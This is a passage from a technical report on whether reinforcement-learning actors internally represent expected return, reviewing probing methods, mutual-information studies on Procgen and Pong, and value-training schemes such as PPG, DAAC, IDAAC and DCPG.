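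The right amount of risk can depend on a quantity closely related to return. For example, suppose a game has one play left and gives a reward only for winning. A safe play always scores 1 point, and a risky one scores 3 points 30% of the time. An agent that needs 1 point should play safe, and one that needs 3 should take the risk. The agent can make this choice from the score without estimating its probability of winning. But the score is closely related to that probability, so a probe for return could succeed on an actor that represents only the score.

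Deciding how long to think is similar. Suppose a language model gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and loses 0.05 for every extra thousand tokens of reasoning. If its current answer has a 97% chance of being right, more reasoning can't be worth the penalty, because it could add at most 0.03 to the expected reward. If the chance is 2%, the model should continue only if more reasoning would raise it by over 5 percentage points per thousand tokens. So a high expected return is enough reason to stop, but when it is low, the model also needs some estimate of how much its answer would improve with more reasoning.

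A recurrent agent, which carries a memory from step to step, can receive past rewards as input and use them to adapt. Suppose one of two levers always gives a reward of 1, the other gives nothing, and the good lever is chosen at random for each run. An agent that can't observe its reward averages half the possible reward, while one that can needs only to try a lever, remember which one is good, and keep pulling it. This requires tracking past reward but not estimating return, because once the agent has found the good lever, its future return is the same whichever lever that is.

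The actor needs more information if the rewards vary. Suppose each lever gives a fixed reward, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the agent has tried only the first. It can keep pulling that lever, or try the second once and then use whichever gives more.

| First lever pays | Pulls left | Expected total from staying | Expected total from trying the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
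| 0.6 | 10 | 6.0 | 6.62 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.0 | 8.65 |

The best choice depends on the first lever's payoff and the number of pulls left. Multiplying the two gives the return from staying with that lever, so an actor that chooses well has the information to calculate that return. But it could also choose perfectly without calculating it, by learning a minimum acceptable payoff for each number of pulls left.

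### Do general agents need a model of the world?

A more general argument for internal prediction concerns agents that can pursue many goals. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that the behaviour of any sufficiently capable agent of this kind determines an approximate model of its environment. This model gives the approximate probability of each next state, given the current state and action.

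The environment must have finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed probabilities, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other. It has no reward function. The agent observes the full state, receives a goal as an input and acts without randomness. Goals can be sequences of up to $n$ subgoals, or choices between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. If $P$ is the true probability of a transition and $\hat{P}$ is the estimate from the agent's behaviour, then

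$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition that happens half the time and goals with up to 101 subgoals, the error is at most 0.07 for a perfect agent and 0.10 for one that succeeds half as often as it could.

The proof extracts the probabilities from the agent's choices when it is given either-or goals. For example, a lift button might work 70% of the time. The agent's goal is to press it 100 times and have either "at most $k$" or "more than $k$" of the presses work, and its first action commits it to one of the two. A perfect agent chooses "more than $k$" when $k$ is 69 or less and "at most $k$" when $k$ is 70 or more, so the switching point shows that the button works about 70% of the time.

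Richens and colleagues also tested a version of this method on agents in a random environment with 20 states. The agents violated the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals, but the recovered models were still accurate on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act randomly or can't observe the full state. The conclusion doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that nothing about the transition probabilities can be inferred from such agents' behaviour, even when it is perfect.

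The theorem concerns value only in a limited sense. If achieving a goal earns 1, the goal's value is its probability of success, so each either-or choice compares two values. An observer could also use the recovered model to calculate the expected return for any reward function, but would have to supply that function, because the same model fits a robot that earns 10 at its dock and one that loses 10 there. The theorem therefore shows that return can be recovered from a general agent's behaviour once the reward is known, which is weaker than showing that it can be decoded from the agent's activations. Richens and colleagues say their proof doesn't show whether the agent uses the model, for example to plan. Experiments on agents that play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban address that question more directly.

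The theorem also doesn't cover most actors in this report, because they learn to maximize one reward function and don't receive goals as inputs. The two-state actor on the assembly line makes perfect decisions, but we can't predict from its behaviour how many parts will come next.

### Is a policy simpler than its value function?

Neither the value function nor the policy is always simpler than the other, and which one is simpler also depends on which value function we mean. An actor might learn to estimate return as a convenient step towards choosing actions if the value function is simpler, but training is less likely to produce such an estimate if the policy is simpler.

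The optimal $Q$ always determines an optimal policy, because the agent can pick the action with the highest value. $V$ can be much simpler than either $Q$ or the policy. If an agent earns 1 for multiplying two numbers correctly and never makes a mistake, its expected return is always 1, even though it must multiply the numbers to choose its answer.

Feng and Zhong give an example of the reverse. The agent receives a circuit of logic gates and computes one gate at a time, earning a reward only if the final output is 1. A good policy simply picks any uncomputed gate whose inputs are known, but predicting the return at the start requires computing the whole circuit's output. Feng and Zhong prove that a network with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable number of neurons can represent the optimal policy. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, no such network can represent the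 optimal value. The agent can therefore act optimally at every step without predicting whether it will be rewarded.

In their formula task, by contrast, the optimal policy and the optimal value are equally hard to compute. Both are NP-complete, so a fast method for either would also solve a large family of difficult problems. The first action depends on the answer because the agent has the option to give up. If the circuit task let the agent quit at the start for 0.5, its first action would also require the circuit's output.

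Dong, Luo and Ma (2019), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that the optimal policy and the optimal value function can both be extremely complex even when the environment is simple. Their state is a number between 0 and 1, written in binary. Each step removes the first digit after the point and shifts the rest to the left, and the agent earns about 1 whenever the first digit is 1. One of its two actions also flips the digit $H$ places along, at a small cost, where $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$. The best policy is to flip that digit if it is 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the graph of the best action against the state has 2,048 pieces. The graph of the optimal value is a fractal.

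Dong and colleagues prove that a network with a fixed number of layers would need a number of neurons that grows exponentially with $H$ to reach even 92% of the best possible return. They also show that when there are two actions, a policy that picks the action with the higher $Q$ has at most twice as many pieces as $Q$. By this measure, the policy can be much simpler than $Q$ but not much more complex.

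Even in this task, the policy doesn't require an estimate of return. The best action depends on one digit, while the return also depends on the digits before it, which the agent can no longer change. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a state that starts with ten 1s has a return about 6.5 higher than an otherwise identical state that starts with ten 0s, but the best action is the same in both. An actor can therefore need a very large network even when it doesn't have to represent return.

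## What do probes find in actors with their own network?

PPO actors that share no layers with their critic contain information about return, and more of it than actors that do share layers. The extra information seems to come from the agent's observations, not from the critic. Most of the evidence comes from Garcin and colleagues' experiments on video games and simulated robots. A smaller study of Pong is suggestive at best, and nobody appears to have published a comparable test of DDPG or soft actor-critic.

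### Training a probe for return

The meaning of a good probe score depends on the labels used to train the probe. The critic's outputs are the easiest labels to get, but they include the critic's mistakes. The return that the agent went on to collect is an alternative that doesn't depend on the critic, but it is noisy. At the charging dock, where the robot drives forward 80% of the time, the return is either 10 or 0, so even an actor that represented the correct value of 8 would predict individual runs badly.

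A high score is also hard to interpret without comparisons. Suppose a robot moves along a line, and its return falls with its distance from a charger at position 0. A linear probe on the raw observation, the robot's position, would fail because return falls in both directions. But an untrained layer with random weights would typically have some neurons that respond only to the right of the charger and others that respond only to the left. A weighted sum of these gives the distance, so a linear probe on the untrained layer would succeed. A high score therefore shows that training put return into an actor only if the probe does better on the trained actor than on both the raw observation and an untrained copy of the network.

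A large probe can also learn much of the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this on a language model. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained probes to predict these labels from the model's activations. The model had never learned the labels, so a probe could succeed only by memorizing each word's label.

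| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random labels | Difference (selectivity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe's 0.1-point advantage on the real task could easily come from memorization. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, uses the same definition of selectivity and warns that a probe with low selectivity may have relied on spurious features. For an agent in a maze, an equivalent control would assign each position a random number and measure how well the probe predicts it.

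Linear probes can miss information that is present in a nonlinear form. In *Reward-based training of recurrent neural networks for cognitive and value-based tasks*, Song, Yang and Wang (2017) trained an actor to watch noisy evidence for "left" or "right" and then choose. If the total evidence is +3 or −3, the actor will probably be right, but if it is 0, the actor can only guess. Expected return therefore depends on the size of the total, not its sign, so a linear probe for expected return would find nothing in the total.

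Their critic was a separate recurrent network that received the actor's activity and chosen actions and learned to predict future reward. It was in effect a nonlinear probe that ran throughout training. Its predictions varied with the strength of the evidence, as expected. This shows that the actor's activity carried the evidence, but the critic could have computed the expected return from it.

In another of their tasks, the actor had to do some of that conversion. On half the trials, it could take a sure reward worth 0.7 times the reward for a right answer. The trained actor took this option more often when the evidence was weak or brief. When it declined the option, it was right more often than on trials without the offer, so its decision depended on how that trial had gone as well as on the trial's difficulty. As in the quiz example, good choices depend on how high the expected return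 is, although the actor could make them by applying a threshold to the size of the evidence.

A probe can also fail because the network is unable to represent the quantity. *When Does Reward Teach State?* checks for this using tasks with a hidden state, such as whether the number of 1s so far is even. A recurrent network trained on labels learned to identify these states perfectly. When the same kind of network was trained with PPO instead, the probe failed on 106 of 153 randomly generated tasks. It still failed on 102 of those 106 when it used data from random play.

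The chance of reward in these tasks depends on the hidden state and the time left, so an actor that lacks the state can't predict its return accurately. Agents without the state earned at least 85% of the best possible reward in only 2 of the 106 tasks, so capable agents without it were rare in this set of tasks.

Even a probe that passes every comparison may have detected something that only correlates with return. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) trained probes to predict the critic's output in a network that the actor and critic share. The probes probably detected the number of squares the agent was about to step on, which almost fully determines the value. That number is useful for planning a route, so an actor might represent it without estimating return.

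### How a policy can pass for a value

Neuroscientists had a similar problem when they looked for value in the brain. Many studies reported that neurons in the striatum, a region involved in learning from reward, encode the value of an action. They usually counted a neuron as encoding an action's value if its firing correlated with the value of exactly one of two actions. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, 2018) showed that neurons in a learner that computes no values can pass this test.

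Their simulated learner stores a single number $W$ and chooses action 1 with probability $P = 1/(1+e^{-W})$. After each choice it changes $W$ by

$$\Delta W = \alpha\,(2R - 1)(a - P)$$

where $R$ is 1 if the learner got a reward and 0 if not, and $a$ is 1 if it chose action 1 and 0 otherwise. With $P = 0.5$ and their $\alpha$ of 0.17, a reward for action 1 raises $W$ by 0.085, and a missing reward lowers it by the same amount. The learner comes to prefer the better action, but stores nothing about how much either action pays.

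Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein then simulated neurons that fire in proportion to $P$, plus noise. The standard test classified 38% of them as encoding the value of an action, against 9.5% expected by chance. $P$ rises with the value of action 1 and falls with the value of action 2, so it correlates with both. But the neurons are noisy, so often only one of the two correlations reaches statistical significance. Adding the learner's actual choices to the analysis only lowered the 38% to 36%.

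Their solution is to test for the *sum* of the two values. Suppose the two actions pay off 90% and 50% of the time in one situation, and 50% and 10% in another. The difference is 0.4 in both, so a policy based on the difference stays the same, but the sums are 1.4 and 0.6. In simulations, 47% of neurons that encoded an action's value correlated with the sum, compared with 6% of policy neurons, which is close to the 5% expected by chance.

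An actor's last layer must contain its preferences between actions, so a probe for advantages will often succeed even if the actor has learned only which actions to prefer. A better test is to probe for the overall value of the state.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein also found that the standard test can give false positives when quantities change slowly. They simulated neurons whose firing drifted at random, unrelated to any task, and 42% of them passed the test. Recordings from the auditory cortex of anaesthetized rats passed 23% of the time when matched with action values from a simulated learner. Two slowly changing series often seem related by chance, and the usual significance tests assume that trials are independent.

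Return also changes slowly within an episode, and an actor's activations may too. If consecutive steps are split between the training and test data, a probe can score well because the test steps are nearly identical to steps it was trained on. *When Does Reward Teach State?* avoids this by assigning whole episodes to one set or the other, but that doesn't remove trends common to all episodes, such as the passing of time. Pairing the activations from each episode with the returns from another could measure these trends. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein did something similar with earlier recordings from rats, comparing each neuron with the action values from other sessions. The proportion of neurons that seemed to encode action value fell from 32% to 3.6%.

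That test may have been too strict. In *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) point out that sessions with similar reward schedules have similar action values, so a real value neuron can match the wrong session well. They reanalysed their own rat recordings with several stricter tests and still found action-value signals in most of the brain areas they examined. Depending on the area, between 26% and 63% of the neurons that responded to action value also correlated with the sum. A positive result is therefore possible under these controls, but the same populations of neurons carried a mix of value and policy signals.

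### What Garcin and colleagues measured

Garcin and colleagues estimated *mutual information* instead of training probes. Mutual information is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If an agent's return is equally likely to be 0 or 10 and its features determine which, the features carry one bit of information about return. Mutual information also captures nonlinear relationships, which a linear probe can miss.

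They ran each trained agent on its training levels and sampled 4,096 time steps. For each step they recorded the features $Z$ and the discounted rewards the agent collected from then until the end of the episode, so $V$ here is the realized return, not the critic's estimate. Their estimator uses each step's three nearest neighbours to check whether steps with similar features also tend to have similar returns.

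The main experiments used the 16 games of Procgen, a benchmark that generates levels at random. The agents trained on 200 levels of each game for 25 million steps, with three algorithms: PPO, PPG (phasic policy gradient) and DCPG, a close variant of PPG. PPG and DCPG include value distillation, so only PPO shows what an actor learns without being trained to predict value. With PPO, giving the actor and critic separate networks changed the information in their features as follows, relative to a shared network:

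| Measure | What more of it makes possible | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| $I(Z;V)$ | Predicting return | +37% | +41% |
| $I(Z;L)$ | Identifying the training level | −20% | +35% |
| $I((Z,Z');A)$ | Identifying the action taken between two consecutive steps | +23% | −48% |
| $I(Z;Z')$ | Telling consecutive steps from unrelated ones | −96% | +324% |

$Z'$ denotes the features one step later. The networks specialize much as the assembly-line theory predicts, except that the real actor also holds value information, which the ideal actor in that example does not need. By these figures, it holds only about 3% less than the critic, although it is not trained to predict value.

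High mutual information between a layer of the actor and return doesn't show that the actor has computed an estimate of return, or that a simple probe could decode one. Processing an observation can't add information to it, so the raw image always contains at least as much information about return as any layer that receives only that image. A photograph of a chessboard, for example, contains a lot of information about who will win, even if nobody has worked it out.

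### Does the extra information come from the critic?

To find out where the extra value information came from, Garcin and colleagues divided the information in the features by the information in the observations:

$$C(Z;V) = \min\left(\frac{I(Z;V)}{I(O;V)},\ 1\right)$$

Here $O$ stands for the observations. The measure is the share of the available value information that the network keeps, capped at 1 because the estimator sometimes underestimates how much information an image contains.

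The actor kept 89.3% of the value information in its observations in the shared network and 90.1% in the separate one, with standard errors of 2 and 4 points. An actor that keeps about the same share but ends up with 37% more value information must be receiving observations that contain roughly 36% more. Garcin and colleagues conclude that the critic influences which situations the agent gets into but doesn't pass knowledge of value from its features to the actor's, at least in PPO. They couldn't test this for PPG and DCPG, which use distillation to transfer value information.

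The critic's estimates can change which policy the actor learns, as the earlier experiments on baselines showed, and a different policy visits different states. There are other possible explanations. Agents with separate networks also played better, and a better player may reach situations where returns vary more and are easier to predict from the screen. The training schedules also differed. The shared network made three passes over each batch, while the separate actor made one and the separate critic made nine.

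A second experiment makes the first of these alternatives less likely. Garcin and colleagues gave the critic an added objective, MICo, that trains it to place observations further apart the more their values differ. In most cases this increased the value information in the agent's observations even though performance generally got worse, so better play can't explain the increase. In PPO, the separate actor's share of the available value information was 93.9% with MICo on the critic and 90.1% without, not a significant difference. When they instead trained the critic to predict the environment's dynamics, the observations generally contained more information about the agent's actions.

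The evidence against a transfer of knowledge is weaker than the evidence that the observations changed. The actor's share started at about 90%, so it could rise by at most 10 points, and the standard errors are large enough to hide a change of several points. A transfer could also have made the information easier for a linear probe to decode without changing the total much.

The actor keeps about 90% of the available information about return but only 52% of the information about which level it is playing. The separate critic keeps 94% of the return information and 88% of the level information. The actor's training therefore seems to preserve return information better than level information. What it preserves could be an estimate of return, or it could be features that help to choose actions and happen to predict return, such as a nearby enemy or a visible goal. Garcin and colleagues report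 no figures for an untrained network, so it is hard to tell how much of this pattern comes from training.

The 96% drop in information about which steps are consecutive is hard to reconcile with the actor representing return accurately. Return usually changes little from one step to the next, so features that tracked it closely would also help distinguish consecutive steps from unrelated ones. The actor's features may contain so little information about value that the amount is still small after a 37% increase, or the information estimator may miss some of the relationship between consecutive features.

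### Does more value information make a better actor?

Two separate networks have about twice as many parameters as one shared network, which could explain why they perform better. Garcin and colleagues tested this by training PPO agents of different sizes, from 0.6 million parameters upwards. Agents with separate networks still scored higher than agents with a shared network and four times as many parameters. The experiment compared only scores, so it doesn't show whether size contributed to the 37% increase in value information.

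They also added objectives to the actor's own training: MICo, predicting the environment's dynamics, predicting advantages, and behaving consistently when the images are altered (data augmentation). The table shows the share of the available information that separate PPO actors kept.

| Objective added to the actor | Value information kept | Level information kept | Effect on PPO's performance |
|---|---|---|---|
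| None | 90.1% | 52.3% | – |
| MICo | 98.6% | 84.7% | Generally worse |
| Advantage prediction | 96.9% | 53.2% | No noticeable change |
| Data augmentation | 89.1% | 54.3% | Better |
| Dynamics prediction | 62.6% | 61.3% | No clear improvement |

The actors that kept the most value information did not perform best. MICo made the actor's features more informative about both value and level, but performance generally fell, which is consistent with the actor overfitting to its training levels. The apparent loss of value information with dynamics prediction may be partly noise, because that figure has a standard error of 12 points.

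The two networks' training objectives also interacted. Used alone, advantage prediction in the actor had little effect on PPO and MICo in the critic harmed it, but using both improved it sharply. The actor then kept all the value information available in the observations, a significant increase, although the observations contained less of it. This is the clearest case of an actor extracting value more thoroughly, but the actor was trained partly to predict a quantity derived from the critic's values.

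Replacing a shared PPO network with separate actor and critic networks ends all training of the actor's layers on value, and performance improves. PPG and DCPG also outperform shared PPO, but they train those layers on value much more, with four times as many updates in these experiments. The extra value training seems to help because of the data it uses. PPG pools the experience from 32 rounds of training before distilling value from it, so each batch is far more varied than in PPO.

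Garcin and colleagues varied the size of these batches in PPG. Distillation improved performance and increased the actor's value information only when the batches were large and varied. The extra updates also gave the actor more information about individual levels, largely regardless of batch size. They suggest that an actor trained on varied data learns relationships between observations and value that hold in every level, while one trained on narrow data is more likely to learn to recognize levels.

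They suggest that which quantity the actor learns about may matter less than whether what it learns holds across levels. Training the actor to predict dynamics improved PPG and DCPG but not PPO, whose batches are smaller, which fits this idea. If they are right, the success of value distillation doesn't show that an actor needs to represent its return, because learning about something else from the same data could help as much.

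The continuous-control experiments used four tasks in Brax, a physics simulator. The agents saw images with an unrelated video playing over them, with different videos in training and testing. The actor and critic specialized here too, so the effect is not limited to video games with a few discrete actions. But Garcin and colleagues list PPO settings for Brax only with separate networks, so the 37% increase and the comparison of shares come from Procgen alone.

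### The Pong study

Dumas, Laurito and colleagues looked for value more directly, in PPO agents that learned two-player Pong. They expected that a policy network would need to represent value internally to choose actions. They mainly studied one agent whose actor and critic had separate convolutional networks, and trained two kinds of probe on the layers of these networks.

The supervised probe learned to predict the critic's output. The unsupervised probe used no labels and relied on Pong being zero-sum, so that a moment worth 0.6 to one player is worth −0.6 to the other. Dumas and colleagues fed each moment to the network twice, once from each player's point of view, and trained the probe to give two outputs that sum to zero. A second term in the training loss kept the probe from always outputting zero. This method adapts contrast-consistent search, an unsupervised technique for finding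 what a network represents.

Both probes found value in the critic, but the unsupervised probe found it only in late layers and with particular versions of the loss. Only the supervised probe found value in the actor. The unsupervised probe instead found which side the ball was on and which side it was approaching. Changing the weight of the loss's second term made little difference.

The unsupervised probe's failure doesn't show that the actor lacks an estimate of value. Any quantity that changes sign when the players swap places, such as the side the ball is on, satisfies the probe's main condition. The result suggests only that the ball's position and direction are more prominent in the actor than value is, which is unsurprising because the actor has to hit the ball. Dumas and colleagues tried to remove these features by normalizing the activations, but didn't test that step thoroughly.

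The supervised probe's success is just as hard to interpret. The critic was poor, and rated most positions as roughly even until the ball had passed the agent's paddle. A probe could reproduce much of that output by detecting whether the ball was behind the paddle, and an actor that tracks the ball would contain this information whether or not it estimated return. Dumas and colleagues also judged both probes from animations of the probes' outputs during play and computed no quantitative scores, so we can't say how accurate the probes were or compare them with probes on the raw image or on an untrained network.

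Pong is also a simple game in which the ball's path largely determines who will score, so value and ball position are hard to separate. A reader of their post suggested creating artificial positions in which the paddle misses the ball by increasing amounts, to see whether the probe's output changes as expected return would. For single-player games, the team has considered comparing the agent's policy with noisier versions of it. The noisier versions should earn less from the same state, so a probe for value should give them lower estimates. The team describes the project as an initial exploration.

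### What about DDPG, TD3 and soft actor-critic?

No published study appears to have probed the actors of DDPG, TD3 (a widely used variant of DDPG with two critics) or soft actor-critic for value. Garcin and colleagues studied only *on-policy* algorithms, which train on data from the current policy, and left *off-policy* ones such as soft actor-critic to future work.

Their results may not carry over. A DDPG actor learns only from the slope of the critic's output, so the critic controls it more directly than in PPO. As in the steering example, its features might track the stakes and so seem to encode return. Off-policy algorithms also reuse old experience, so a change in the policy takes longer to affect the data the networks train on.

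Soft actor-critic agents that observe images are often unsuitable for the test because their actor and critic share the convolutional layers that process the images. *PAMD* (2026), which compares ways of learning features for such agents, describes a standard setup in which the critic's training updates these shared layers. A value probe on them would mostly measure what the critic had learned. An agent that receives joint angles and speeds as numbers would be a better subject because it usually has no such layers.

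A useful experiment would change the return without changing the best action. For example, a robot could earn a fixed bonus at every step, whatever it did, in the half of its episodes when a lamp was on. If all episodes had the same fixed length, the critic would have to represent the lamp to predict return, but the slope of the true $Q$ with respect to the action would be the same with the lamp on or off. If the trained actor's late layers carried less information about the lamp than an untrained network's, the actor would probably have discarded this part of return. If they instead combined the lamp bonus with the robot's other expected rewards in a single direction that predicted total return, an internal estimate of return would be much more plausible.

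## What changes when the actor and critic share a network?

When the actor and critic share layers, the critic's training shapes the actor's features. A probe will then find an estimate of return in those layers whether or not the actor uses it. Researchers report better agents both from training this estimate into the actor and from keeping it out.

### Common layers and two heads

In a shared network, the observation passes through a stack of common layers that turn it into a list of features, $h$. An action head converts the features into action probabilities, and a value head converts them into a single number. For language models, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual value head as a weighted sum of the features plus a constant:

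$$V(s) = w \cdot h + b$$

The algorithm trains the whole network on one summed loss:

$$L = L_{\text{actor}} + c \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\left(V(s) - \hat{R}\right)^2$$

Here $L_{\text{actor}}$ is the actor's loss, such as the negative of PPO's clipped objective, $\hat{R}$ is the critic's target, and $c$ is the *value-loss coefficient*. Each head receives gradients only from its own term, while the shared layers receive gradients from both.

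Like the value head, a linear probe is a weighted sum of features plus a constant. A probe for the critic's output can therefore score perfectly on the last shared layer by copying the value head's weights $w$ and bias $b$. This would work even in an untrained network, where the value head's output is meaningless. Once the critic has learned to predict return, a linear probe can also decode return itself from that layer.

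Even in a shared network, the action head may not use the critic's estimate. Suppose the last shared layer of an assembly-line agent has two features, one for the number of parts left and one for whether the current part is defective. The value head uses only the first, and the action head uses only the second. Changing the first feature could then change the critic's estimate by any amount without affecting the agent's decisions.

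Larger shared networks have room to represent the value estimate without affecting the policy. Suppose the last shared layer has 256 features and a linear head computes scores for 15 actions. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the action probabilities unchanged, so the probabilities depend on at most 14 directions in the features. The activations can vary in at least 242 other directions without changing what the agent does, and the value estimate could depend partly or wholly on those directions.

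### When the two losses conflict

Suppose the actor and critic share one feature, $h = wx$, which measures how close a robot is to its charging dock. The value head outputs $V = h$. The action head gives accelerating a score of $2 - h$ and braking a score of 0, so the robot tends to brake near the dock. With $w = 2$ and $x = 1$, the critic's estimate is 2 and the robot accelerates half the time.

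The robot now accelerates and gets a return of 5, which is 3 more than the critic predicted. To raise its estimate, the critic needs a larger $w$, and its loss pulls the weight up by 3. To make accelerating more likely, the actor needs a smaller $w$, and its loss pulls the weight down by $3 \times 0.5 = 1.5$. The coefficient decides the result:

| Value-loss coefficient $c$ | Critic's pull | Actor's pull | Total |
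|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.3 | −1.5 | −1.2 |
| 0.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 1 | +3 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| 10 | +30 | −1.5 | +28.5 |

With $c = 1$, the change to this weight makes accelerating less likely, even though accelerating went better than expected. With $c = 0.1$, the change makes the critic's estimate worse. No value of $c$ lets a change to this weight improve both the actor and the critic, though the heads can adjust their own weights to compensate. The right value also depends on the task, because advantage normalization keeps the actor's gradient about the same size when rewards grow, while the critic's gradient grows with them.

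Andrychowicz and colleagues compared separate and shared networks on five simulated robot tasks. For each task, they sampled 4,000 combinations of network settings and trained three agents with each. Some combinations had separate networks, and others had a shared network with a coefficient of 0.001, 0.1, 1, 10 or 100 on the critic's loss. Separate networks had a higher 95th percentile of performance on four of the five tasks. This percentile is roughly what someone could expect from the best of 20 random combinations. The very wide range of coefficients may have put shared networks at a disadvantage, since a bad coefficient can make an otherwise good agent perform poorly.

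Separate networks can also have different sizes. On the running task HalfCheetah, the best agents had 16 to 32 neurons per layer in the actor and 256 in the critic. A wider critic never seemed to hurt, but an actor that was too wide or too narrow could do much worse.

### Phasic Policy Gradient: distilling value into the actor

Those robots observed joint angles and speeds. A network that observes images must first learn to extract useful features from them, and the critic's loss can help. Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020) found in *Phasic Policy Gradient* that sharing the network was critical for PPO on the Procgen games. Raileanu and Fergus (2021) explain in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that the actor's gradients are sparse and noisy, while the value loss gives the shared layers a denser and steadier signal.

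Cobbe and colleagues wanted the features without the interference, so PPG alternates between two phases:

1. In the policy phase, PPO trains the actor and a separate critic for 32 rounds, with one pass over each round's data.
2. In the auxiliary phase, the program makes six passes over the data from all 32 rounds. It trains a second value head, attached to the actor's network, on the critic's targets, and penalizes any change in the action probabilities.

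Each round contains 65,536 time steps, so an auxiliary phase uses data from about 2.1 million steps. A full run of 100 million steps has only about 48 of these phases.

The second value head serves only to shape the actor's features and isn't used to choose actions or estimate advantages. The auxiliary phase trains value into the actor's layers while a penalty holds the actor's behaviour nearly constant, so value becomes decodable from those layers without the actor using it. The actor may start to rely on the new features in the next policy phase, but a probe couldn't show whether it does.

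PPG learned faster than a carefully tuned version of PPO in nearly every game. Cobbe and colleagues found that running the auxiliary phase every few rounds instead of every 32 made the agent perform worse, which they attribute to interference with the actor's training. PPG's actor needs only one pass over its data, while PPO does best with three. PPO's extra passes seem to help only because they train the critic more.

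One variant replaces the two networks with a single network shared by the actor and critic, and lets the critic's gradient reach the shared layers only during the auxiliary phase. It did almost as well as the standard version, so most of the benefit comes from when and how the value loss trains those layers. *DNA* (2022) keeps two networks and a separate distillation phase, but distils from the current batch instead of a large store of earlier experience.

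### IDAAC: keeping value out of the actor

Raileanu and Fergus argue that value prediction makes an actor memorize its training levels. Their example comes from Ninja, a Procgen game in which the agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching a goal on the right. Two levels open with the same arrangement of platform and bombs but different backgrounds. A trained PPO agent finishes one in 24 steps and the other in 50. With a discount factor of 0.999, the opening screens have values of 9.76 and 9.51, although the best action in both is to move right.

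The layout of the opening screen doesn't show how long the level is. To predict values accurately, the network has to recognize the level, for example by learning that a black background means a short one. An actor that shares those layers can then overfit to its training levels, as in the assembly-line example. PPO did estimate a higher value for the shorter level. Its estimates also rose almost linearly during a Ninja level, which suggests it had learned how many steps remained.

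Their first algorithm, DAAC (decoupled advantage actor-critic), uses separate networks and trains the actor to predict the advantage of the action it took. Moving right has about the same advantage in both Ninja levels, so learning to predict it is less likely to make the actor distinguish between them. The prediction task still gives the actor's layers a useful extra training signal, and it makes the advantage decodable from them by construction.

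IDAAC (invariant DAAC) adds a third network, which takes the actor's features for two moments from the same episode and predicts which came first. The actor's layers are trained to make this prediction as uncertain as possible. In a game like Ninja, the number of steps left almost determines the return, so this training pushes the actor to discard much of the information about return that it could otherwise encode.

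The evidence that predicting value hurts performance on new levels comes mainly from two altered versions of DAAC, which Raileanu and Fergus tested on four games with five runs each. One had separate networks but trained the actor to predict value instead of advantage. The other had a shared network that predicted both. Both versions did worse than DAAC on new levels. The first comparison is more informative because that version's critic was separate and should have been as accurate as DAAC's.

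Raileanu and Fergus also trained PPO on between 200 and 10,000 levels and found that agents with larger value errors did better on new levels. This is weaker evidence, because training on more levels makes values harder to predict and also makes the policy more general. Larger value errors would therefore accompany better generalization even if value prediction did no harm. Raileanu and Fergus say they have no firm theoretical argument for why predicting advantages helps. *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026) nevertheless follows their reasoning and adopts DAAC because an actor that shares the critic's features is expected to overfit.

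### DCPG and the contradiction

Moon, Lee and Song (2022), in *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, also start from the idea that critics memorize levels, but they propose training the critic better rather than separating it from the actor. They measured memorization by comparing the critic's gradients for pairs of states. If the gradients point the same way, correcting the estimate for one state also improves the other. The more levels PPG trained on, the less its critic's gradients aligned.

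DCPG (delayed-critic policy gradient) has one shared network and PPG's two phases. The policy phase trains the actor while holding the critic's outputs steady, and the auxiliary phase trains the critic on the large store of data while holding the action probabilities steady. The critic's gradients agreed with one another more than PPG's did. Its estimates were too low early in training because they lagged behind the improving policy, but they caught up later. A probe on a DCPG actor early in training would therefore tend to find the value of an older, worse policy.

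Moon and colleagues tested whether DCPG did well only because its critic gave better advantages. They computed the advantages with a separate critic, trained as in PPG, and used the delayed value loss only to train the actor's features. This version still beat PPG on new levels in the four games they tested, so the delayed loss seems to produce better features.

The table shows average scores on new Procgen levels, as a percentage of PPO's score in the same paper.

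| Algorithm | Value training of the actor's layers | Raileanu and Fergus | Moon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | In every update | 100 | 100 |
| DAAC | None | 162 | 137 |
| IDAAC | None | 164 | – |
| PPG | Occasional, on large batches | 152 | 160 |
| DCPG | Occasional, on large batches | – | 185 |

The two papers rank DAAC and PPG in opposite orders. Moon and colleagues note that the original DAAC results used different settings for each game, while their own use the same settings for all 16 games. The ranking is therefore as much evidence about tuning as about value. Even Raileanu and Fergus found that PPG outscored DAAC on the training levels, 145 to 131.

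Distilling value into the actor and removing value from it thus both improve on PPO. Garcin and colleagues attribute this to the size and variety of the batches. The altered DAAC fits their account, because its actor learned to predict value from the same small, recent batches it used for policy updates.

The papers also disagree about plain PPO with separate actor and critic networks. Raileanu and Fergus report that Cobbe and colleagues found it learned far worse than shared PPO, with no sign of progress in many games. Garcin and colleagues found that it did better than shared PPO, possibly because they gave the separate critic extra training.

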